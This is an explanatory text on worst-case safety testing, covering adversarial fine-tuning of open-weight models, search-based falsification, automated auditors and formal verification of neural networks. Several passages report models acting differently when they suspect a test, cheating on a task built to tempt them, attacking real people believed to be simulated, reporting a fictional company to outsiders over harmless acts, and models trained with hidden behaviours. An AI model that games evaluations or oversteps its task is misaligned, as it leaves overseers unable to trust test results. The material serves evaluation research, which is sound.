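OpenAI chose a value of $B$ before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed the adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the adversary's place and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

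They compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others, and the two were about equal on average in a separate set of tests with the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

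Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss would give outsiders much that they couldn't already get. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before modification. The modified version was generally the most capable of the open models, but the researchers had not modified the others. The comparison therefore understates what those models could do and probably exaggerates how much the release added to the danger.

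The study gives only a lower limit on $W(B)$, because it measured the most capable version that one team managed to make, and another team might do better with the same budget. Still, OpenAI's researchers had the company's own training tools and probably more skill than most outsiders, so their estimate is more convincing than one from a casual attempt. The estimate also goes out of date as methods improve. A developer can then repeat the study, but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

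### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may notice signs that it is being tested and respond to those as well, which would break premise 5. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often state that a particular interaction is a test and occasionally change their behaviour in response. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it.

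Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are separate properties, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. To correct their results, testers would need to know how much the model's behaviour changed and in which direction, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either.

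Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

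Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. These results suggest that the agent's guess about a test's purpose is a separate factor that testers seldom vary deliberately.

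A smaller experiment found a strong effect in the expected direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task and a line chosen because it seemed especially revealing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. The line also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may be why it had an effect when the plain statement in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment did not.

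If a system responds to signs of a test, testers measure $d(x, c)$ instead of $d(x)$, where $x$ is the real stimulus and $c$ is whatever gives the test away. This matters most when the stakes are highest, because those situations are the hardest to stage convincingly. Nobody will give an agent access to a real bank's payment system to see whether it steals, so testers have to build an imitation, which may differ from the real system in ways the agent can detect. Testers may therefore be unable to deliver the hardest real stimulus.

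A system can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which a model attacked real people during a test, and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

More realistic tests help, but each new model may detect details that its predecessor missed. Developers can also compare test results with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference that Hsu and Arnesen measured. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of staging, but it can only show how a system handles situations that have already occurred,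 which may be too late if the worst case is rare and disastrous.

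## Searching for the worst case

When engineers cannot work out which stimulus is hardest, they can have a computer search for it. They first define the set of stimuli to search, usually by giving each factor a range. The computer picks a stimulus, runs the system on it, usually in simulation, and scores how close the system came to failing. It uses the scores so far to choose the next stimulus, and continues until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

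Engineers call this *falsification*, because a single failure disproves the claim that the system is safe throughout the set. Falsification requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), such methods are often the only feasible option for large systems.

### Turning a requirement into a score

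The shortest distance between a car and a pedestrian is an easy score to use, but rules with several parts need more thought. Two aircraft have a *near mid-air collision* if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With $h_t$ and $v_t$ for the two separations at time $t$, in feet, a standard score is

$$d(x) = \min_t \, \max\big(h_t - 500,\; v_t - 100\big).$$

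The score uses the maximum because either separation alone keeps the aircraft safe, and the minimum to pick out the most dangerous moment. A score below zero means a near mid-air collision.

Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate such a score. Suppose that in one encounter the aircraft pass at the same altitude, 900 feet apart, and in another they pass 350 feet apart vertically and 100 feet apart horizontally. The scores, in feet beyond the limit, are 400 and 250, so the second encounter looks more dangerous. If testers instead measure the excess as a fraction of the limit, the scores are 0.8 and 2.5, and the first looks more dangerous. Both scales classify the same encounters as failures, but they lead the search in different directions.

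### Random and guided search

The simplest search tries stimuli at random. If failures fill 1/100,000 of the space, the chance that 10,000 random tests hit at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A 95 percent chance takes about 300,000 tests. At five minutes per simulation, that is nearly three years on one computer.

Scores can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a single factor has 100,000 settings, the system fails at one of them, and the score falls steadily towards that setting from both sides. The computer tests two neighbouring settings in the middle, discards the half containing the one with the higher score, and repeats this with the remaining half. After 17 rounds, or 34 tests, only the failing setting is left.

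Using scores to guide the search works only if scores worsen near the failure. If every setting except the failing one gets the same score, as happens when testers record only pass or fail, a pass gives no clue about where to look next, and the search does no better than choosing at random. Scores can even steer the search away from the failure if the system does slightly better at settings close to it.

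In practice, a search can often move step by step from bad cases to worse ones. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on agents that learned by trial and error. Guided searches found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find, or would have missed. Some were in places where a person would not have looked. Agents that navigated mazes as well as people did on average still failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes.

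### An evolutionary search, step by step

*Evolutionary search* borrows its method from breeding. The computer starts with a *population* of random stimuli, keeps those with the worst scores, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Suppose testers want to know when an automated car hits a pedestrian who steps into the road. These figures are invented:

| Test | Car's speed | Light, as a share of full daylight | Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | Closest approach |
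|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | 90% | 40 m | 29 m |
| B | 50 km/h | 80% | 30 m | 6 m |
| C | 40 km/h | 20% | 35 m | 14 m |
| D | 30 km/h | 60% | 45 m | 34 m |

The computer selects B and C as parents because the car came closest to the pedestrian in those tests. It then mixes their settings, a step called *crossover*. One child takes its speed and distance from B and its light from C, and the car stops only 1 metre short. Finally, the computer makes a small random change, or *mutation*. It shortens the distance from 30 to 27 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian.

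Nobody had to specify in advance that darkness or speed makes the task harder. The search can still get stuck at a stimulus where every small change improves the score, even though a much worse stimulus exists elsewhere. Mutation and a varied population make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

### The likeliest path to a failure

Some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn little about their own car from a search that reports this collision. Adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure.

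The simulation runs in short steps. At each step $t$, the search chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. A statistical model of the surroundings gives the probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of that disturbance in the current situation $s_t$. The search tries to maximise

$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

on the condition that the run ends in a failure.

The computer can't identify in advance which runs end in failure, so it learns to find them from rewards. Each step earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of all the $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. A run that ends in failure also earns a bonus $R$, while one that ends safely loses points equal to the *miss distance*, which measures how far it was from failure.

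The bonus has to be large. Suppose the logarithms add up to −40 for a run that ends in a collision, and to −10 for a much likelier run that misses by 2 metres. Without a bonus, the totals are −40 and −12, so the search ranks the harmless run higher. With a bonus of 100, the collision run scores 60 and ranks higher.

Lee and colleagues used *tree search*, in which every branch is a disturbance and every fork is a situation. In each round, the computer follows branches from the start until it reaches a situation it hasn't seen. It adds this situation to the tree, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the total reward to update the average for each branch it followed. At a fork, it takes the branch with the highest value of

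$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, $n$ is how often the computer has tried the branch, and $c$ is a constant. With $N = 100$ and $c = 10$, a branch tried 50 times gets about 3 extra points, and one tried twice gets about 15. The search therefore returns to promising branches without giving up on neglected ones.

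Researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X isn't a trained neural network, but the researchers had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. They controlled the simulation by choosing the starting numbers for its random-number generator, and could replay any encounter by reusing the same numbers.

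Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so this isn't a failure rate. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, and a pilot told to climb then started climbing from below the other aircraft. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed one.

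The method can also compare two versions of a system. The computer runs both through the same encounter and earns rewards when the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Developers could use this after retraining an AI component.

The most likely failure that a search finds depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with a neural network that learned which disturbances to choose. The network found failures with higher probabilities, so tree search had missed the most likely ones. The result also depends on the statistical model. If the model understates how often pedestrians run, the search will underestimate the probability of collisions with running pedestrians.

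### Dividing the search between the camera and the car

A system with a camera has too many possible inputs to search directly. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) narrowed the search by first working out when the camera's errors could matter.

The main example was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, approaching a stationary car. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relied on a neural network to recognise the stationary car in the camera image. A run counted as a failure if the cars collided.

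They started by replacing the network with two stand-ins, one that was always right and one that was always wrong. Neither needs any images, so the computer had to search only the starting speed, from 0 to 40 miles per hour, and the starting distance, from 0 to 60 metres. The network's answers matter only in the *region of uncertainty*:

$$U_{\text{uncertain}} = U_{\text{right}} \setminus U_{\text{wrong}}$$

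This is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect stand-in but unsafe with the one that is always wrong. From any other starting condition, the system either crashes even with perfect vision or stops safely even when its vision is always wrong.

Next, they examined the real network on 1,000 generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but to miss cars in the middle of the road. Finally, they ran the complete system with the real network on the suspicious cases:

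| Speed | Distance | Picture | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Car missed | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Car missed | −23.86 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Car moved sideways and recognised | 9.09 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Car missed | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Car missed | 9.93 | No collision |

The last two errors were harmless, although a test of the network alone would have counted them the same as the others. Dreossi and colleagues also found an isolated error by a newer network, Inception-v3, surrounded by correct answers. The car in that picture was less than 5 metres away, and the system used radar at that range, so the error made no difference. The worst case for an AI component may therefore not be the worst case for the system around it.

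The division saves work only where engineers can link the two searches. Dreossi and colleagues set the link between picture and distance by hand and varied only three features of one scene. Their search did not cover cases where the network misses a car because of a reflection or an unusual trailer.

### The hazard boundary

A search for one network's failures loses much of its value once developers retrain the network. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by searching over everything the component might output. The search looks for the *hazard boundary*, where combinations of a driving situation and a component's output change from safe to unsafe. A guard could then use the boundary to monitor any future version of the component.

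The tests ran Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Pylot failed if it came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Seven factors, such as weather and road shape, described the situation. Another 22 described what the obstacle detector reported: for each of two objects, its type, when it appeared and disappeared, and where it was in the image.

The same test can have different outcomes because CARLA moves pedestrians at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore defined the boundary by probability. A combination counted as close to the boundary if about 10 percent of the tests in its neighbourhood were unsafe and the whole confidence interval for that percentage fell within a set range.

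Their method, MLCSHE, breeds situations and outputs in separate populations. A situation has no score of its own, so the computer pairs it with several outputs and gives it the score of its best pairing. It treats outputs in the same way. The researchers compared this with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that breeds whole combinations. Each method had 1,300 simulations per run and ten runs. These are the average numbers of distinct boundary cases per run, at the loosest of the three main definitions of "distinct":

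| Permitted share of unsafe tests nearby | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1–10.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.3–12.7% | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5.5–14.5% | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 1–19% | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| Up to 28% | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

MLCSHE found far more cases in the two widest ranges. In the middle row its lead was not statistically significant, and in the row above that, MLCSHE found nothing while the genetic algorithm found 12. The number of simulations needed for 95 percent confidence explains much of this. The narrowest range would require about 4,300 in one neighbourhood, more than three times as many as a whole run allows. The next range requires nearly 500, which a method can manage only by concentrating on a small area, as the genetic algorithm did, whereas MLCSHE spread its tests more widely.

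Random search did badly throughout, so guidance clearly helped here. It is less clear how much guidance would help with other systems. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing, which limited them to one driving system, one simulator and city driving.

### Scenarios written by language models

All these searches vary factors that someone has listed. Language models may help widen the list, because they can describe a situation in words and then turn that description into settings for a simulator. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that does this on a laptop, for testing robots and other autonomous machines.

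One model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, and writes a scenario, including where each obstacle stands. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first model revises it. The simulator runs the scenario and measures how the machine performed. If the result was revealing, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it writes a different kind. Hodge and colleagues report that this method found more unusual cases and more hazards than the methods they compared it with.

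A language model uses general knowledge that random mutation lacks. For example, it might rate a pallet as more dangerous near a blind corner. But much of that knowledge comes from what people have written about danger, so the model may miss the same dangers they missed. The critic could also reject a strange scenario that would have exposed a real fault.

### Automated auditors

Testers also use AI to search for harmful behaviour in language models. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this purpose, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short *seed instruction* describing what to investigate. An *auditor* model plans the test and talks to the *target* model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A *judge* model then scores the transcript for behaviour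 such as deception.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some tests placed the model being tested in a fictional company whose documents revealed wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to report the company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

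An auditor can reveal that a scenario is a test by inventing implausible details. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, rewrote many old ones, and introduced a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. The rewritten seeds and the filter together reduced how often Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3 percent. But the changes also hid temptations among ordinary material, and some targets apparently never noticed them, so a more realistic test can make a model look safer than it is.

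Another approach is to start from a real coding session, which the auditor in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes over partway through and continues for several turns. The length of an audit still limits what it can find. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), for example, the auditor had at most 30 turns, so the experiments could not reveal behaviour that appears only later.

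### The worst result found is a lower limit

Let $T$ be the stimuli that the search tried, out of the whole set $S$. Since $T$ is part of $S$,

$$\min_{x \in T} d(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in S} d(x).$$

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst response the search has found, and it may be worse. If a car stopped 2 metres short of an obstacle in the worst of a million tests, another stimulus may still cause a crash.

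Many image classifiers seemed able to withstand adversarial examples because the available searches found few that worked. Kohli and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2018 in which stronger searches found failures that earlier ones had missed, reducing the accuracy of such classifiers to essentially zero. A defence can hide failures without removing them by flattening the score around each image, so that a simple search has no slope to follow.

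The same thing can happen with today's auditors. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a specially trained auditor obtained an average harm score of 82.1 from Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 13.0 for Petri, although the two also used different test environments.

A long search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety, and it is stronger evidence if the same search has found failures in similar systems. Engineers can rule out a worse case only by proving an upper limit on how bad a failure can be.

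### Impossible tasks and simulator errors

A search can also find failures that don't matter. Some of Lee and colleagues' near mid-air collisions required a pilot to steer the opposite way from the instruction for several seconds before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. Testers can penalise such behaviour in the search's score. Corso and colleagues mention a search that penalised other drivers for breaking traffic laws. The penalty has to be moderate because some real drivers break traffic laws.

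In other cases, no system could have succeeded. Suppose a warehouse robot fails to deliver a package. Its software may be faulty, or a pallet may block every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these causes by giving the same task to a separate planning program. If the planner finds a safe route, the fault lies with the robot. If it finds none, the paper attributes the failure to the surroundings. This second conclusion is weaker, because the planner searches only to a limited depth and might miss a safe route.

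Simulator errors are especially a problem when testers search for extreme scores. Suppose a car would really pass each of 10,000 tests with 3 metres to spare, and the simulator's error in that distance has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. About 13 tests will then show a collision that would not really happen, and a search for the lowest score will tend to return those tests. Testers need to repeat the worst cases in a more accurate simulator or on a test track before they trust the results.

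Real failures that the simulator misses are harder to catch. If it doesn't reproduce glare from a wet road, the search will never find a failure that glare causes, and testers will have no reason to check for one. The lower limit holds for the real system only once testers have reproduced the simulated failure there. Even a crude simulator can be useful, though. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which one revealed faults in a robot's navigation.

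### Comparing search methods

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that no search method is best in general if testers know nothing about the system. When every possible system is equally likely, all methods that cover the same set need the same number of tests on average.

For example, suppose there are three stimuli, A, B and C, and the system passes or fails on each. This gives eight possible systems. A tester who tries A, then B, then C finds the first failure on the first test for four of the systems, on the second for two and on the third for one. The remaining system never fails. The counts are the same for any other order.

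The assumption is extreme because it implies that a pass on one stimulus gives no evidence about a similar one. Real systems usually have some regularity, and guided searches beat random search at DeepMind and in CARLA because they use it. But a method that works well on one car may do no better than random search on another car with different regularities. Testers also can't simply trust whichever method creates the harshest situations. Weng and colleagues found that a robot can pass a more aggressive test and fail a milder one, and Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested autopilots.

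The results of comparisons on real systems can also change with the number of tests, the settings of each method and the scoring rule. In the CARLA study, the best method depended on how close to the boundary a case had to be. According to Anthropic, Petri's scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on how many seed instructions could trigger the behaviour.

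Testers can compare search methods more fairly by planting faults and counting how many each method finds. *AuditBench* (2026) does this for language models, using models that its developers trained to have hidden behaviours. Testers then know what a search has missed, which they never do with an ordinary system. A method that finds most of the planted faults may still miss natural ones, which were not chosen to be findable.

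## Proving a limit on the worst case

To rule out a worse response than a search has found, engineers need a proof that covers every stimulus in the set, including untested ones. *Formal verification* produces such proofs. A program called a *verifier* uses the network's parameters to calculate a *certified bound*, a limit on the response that holds for every stimulus in the set.

Let $\underline{d}$ be a certified lower bound on the system's distance from failure. Together with the worst result from a search of the stimuli $T$, it brackets the true worst case:

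$$\underline{d} \;\le\; \min_{x \in S} d(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in T} d(x)$$

If $\underline{d}$ is above zero, the system passes everywhere in $S$, and testers don't need to know which stimulus is hardest.

### A small network by hand

In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This operation is the *rectified linear unit*, or $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Take a network with two such neurons and two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

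$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose the network fails if $y$ exceeds 1.5. The simplest way to check whether it can is *interval arithmetic*, which carries ranges through the calculation instead of single numbers. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the left-hand neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1. The same is true of the right-hand neuron, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2.

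The upper limit of 2 is correct but *loose*, because $y$ never gets near it. The left-hand neuron outputs 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the right-hand neuron only when the values are swapped, so they can't both output 1 at once. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection between the neurons, and because its limit of 2 is more than 1.5, it can't rule out a failure.

*Case splitting* can find the true maximum of $y$ by considering two cases separately. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the right-hand neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1$ is at most $x_2$, the left-hand neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the network never fails.

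Verifiers can also tighten a bound without splitting, by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. If $z = x_1 - x_2$, the right-hand neuron receives $-z$, and

$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1.$$

The $z$ cancels because the lines preserve the connection between the neurons. Carrying limits forward through a network in this way, as ranges or as lines, is called *bound propagation*. Here the lines happen to give the exact answer, but in a deeper network each line leaves some slack, which can build up from layer to layer until the final bound is useless.

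### Why the cost grows

Each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 such neurons there are $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Verifiers avoid checking most cases individually by using *branch and bound*. The program calculates a bound for the whole set, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the set in two and calculates a bound for each part. Once a bound rules out failure in a part, the program discards every case in it. It also never needs to split on a neuron whose total stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the set. A larger set usually leaves more neurons undecided, so small sets take much less computation to verify.

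Some networks remain hard for every known method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases made by translating logic puzzles called 3-SAT formulas into small ReLU networks. Each network has an input that breaks its requirement only if the puzzle has a solution, so verifying the network means proving that the puzzle has none. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of their size.

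### Complete and incomplete methods

A *complete* method, given enough time, either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. An *incomplete* method may stop without an answer. In the example, interval arithmetic is incomplete because it can't settle whether $y$ ever exceeds 1.5. Case splitting settles this question. If the limit were 0.9 instead, case splitting would lead to the counterexample $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. Both methods are *sound*, meaning that whatever they prove is true.

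Incomplete methods are often far faster than complete ones. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a talk about work at Airbus, compared the two on a network from ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X that advises aircraft to turn. The researchers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes. An incomplete method proved 74 percent of them safe in 15 minutes, while a complete method took 198 hours. Engineers can therefore run the fast method first and use the slow one only on the remaining boxes.

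### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 of them on 3,373 cases in the main track. Each case consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 cases, or 94 percent, by proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that used bound propagation without branch and bound proved the requirement in only 544.

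These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Size | Requirement | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Correct advice in stated ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | 7 layers | Same label after a small change to every pixel | 38 of 60 |
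| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label after a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the verifier solved all of its cases. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The comparison also favours VGG-16, because its cases had an average time limit of 20 minutes, against 100 seconds for the transformers, and the designers of the transformer cases had removed the easy ones.

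They had also removed most cases with counterexamples, which makes one result hard to interpret. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but a faulty verifier that declared everything safe would have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that these cases may not expose such faults.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors and solved 3,108 cases. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output its proof, so that a separate program can check it.

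Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and the order of the steps can change the result slightly. A network that passes verification by a tiny margin may therefore still fail in the product.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives up certainty to work on networks of any size. Engineers build a new classifier around the original instead of analysing the original itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the original network classify each copy, and returns the most common label.

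Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network labels a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies "bus". Now someone alters the original image. Let $r$ be the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$ as well, but if $r$ is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of "bus" labels can't change much. It stays at or above

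$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The label remains "bus" while this share is above one half, which is true whenever $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the label is safe against any alteration smaller than 0.32.

That covers a change of 0.3 in a single pixel value. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a colour photograph, each value can change by only about 0.0008, a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

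The guarantee is probabilistic because engineers have to estimate $p$ from a sample. If the network labels 940 of 1,000 noisy copies "bus", they can be 99.9 percent confident that $p$ is at least 0.9. The certificate could still be wrong if the sample was unusually favourable. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each decision and may be less accurate because of the noise.

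### The proved set and the real world

Each of these proofs covers a set of inputs that someone has defined numerically. For an image, this is usually a small neighbourhood around one photograph. In one group of competition cases, an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The best verifiers solved 99 of the 100 cases, but a real robot's camera will move much further when a wheel crosses the edge of a carpet. Similarly, a small neighbourhood around a photograph of an empty road does not include an image of a child running out from behind a parked van.

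Larger neighbourhoods quickly become unprovable, even for networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network classified 83.5 percent of the original photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0 percent would keep the correct label if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

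Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods can't provide guarantees for real systems of this kind. They argue that verifiers can handle only a limited number of neurons or of inputs that change, and that the systems work in open environments, often without a complete specification. They recommend statistical guarantees instead.

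Researchers have tried to make the input sets more realistic by describing a real change, such as the slant of handwriting, with a few numbers. In another group of competition cases, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly or find one that it misreads. Several verifiers solved all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples in the other 8. Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the stated limits, but it doesn't cover the smudges on real envelopes if the generator can't produce them.

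The objection is much weaker for components with few, well-defined inputs. ACAS Xu's networks receive five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft, so engineers can state ranges that cover much of what the system will meet. Local proofs about single photographs cover far less of a system's possible inputs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) goes beyond the network's advice and derives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. Such a limit still depends on how accurately the encounter model describes real aircraft.

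### Airbus's braking-distance network

Airbus has a component of this kind. An aircraft that warns its crew of a possible runway overrun has to calculate how far it needs to stop. Engineers have a reference model for this, but it takes too much memory and computing time to run on board, so Airbus researchers trained small networks to imitate it. If a network overestimates the distance, the crew may get an unnecessary warning. If it underestimates the distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The safety requirement is therefore

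$$N(x) \ge f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the domain},$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's estimate and $f(x)$ is the reference model's.

Ordinary training produced a network that underestimated the distance in 55 percent of tests. Ducoffe described both a statistical remedy and a formal one.

In the statistical remedy, the researchers raised all the network's estimates by enough that none was too low on a separate set of 181,000 examples. They could then guarantee, with a one-in-a-billion risk of being wrong, that the network's estimates would be too low for at most 4 in 10,000 inputs. This method required no knowledge of how braking works, but it permits rare failures, and the rate holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the examples.

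The formal remedy rules out underestimates. Engineers know which direction is harder for each factor, as they do with a car's stopping distance, so the researchers divide the domain into boxes and run the reference model only at the hardest corner of each. The verifier calculates a lower limit on the network's estimates across each box. If this limit is at least the reference distance at the hardest corner, the network can't underestimate anywhere in the box.

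For example, suppose a box covers speeds from 60 to 62 metres per second, and the reference distance rises from 1,400 to 1,480 metres across it. If the verifier proves that the network's estimate is always at least 1,485 metres, the box is safe. If it can prove only a minimum of 1,470 metres, it splits the box and calculates tighter limits on the network's estimate, without running the reference model again. A complete verification of the braking network took less than ten hours on a laptop.

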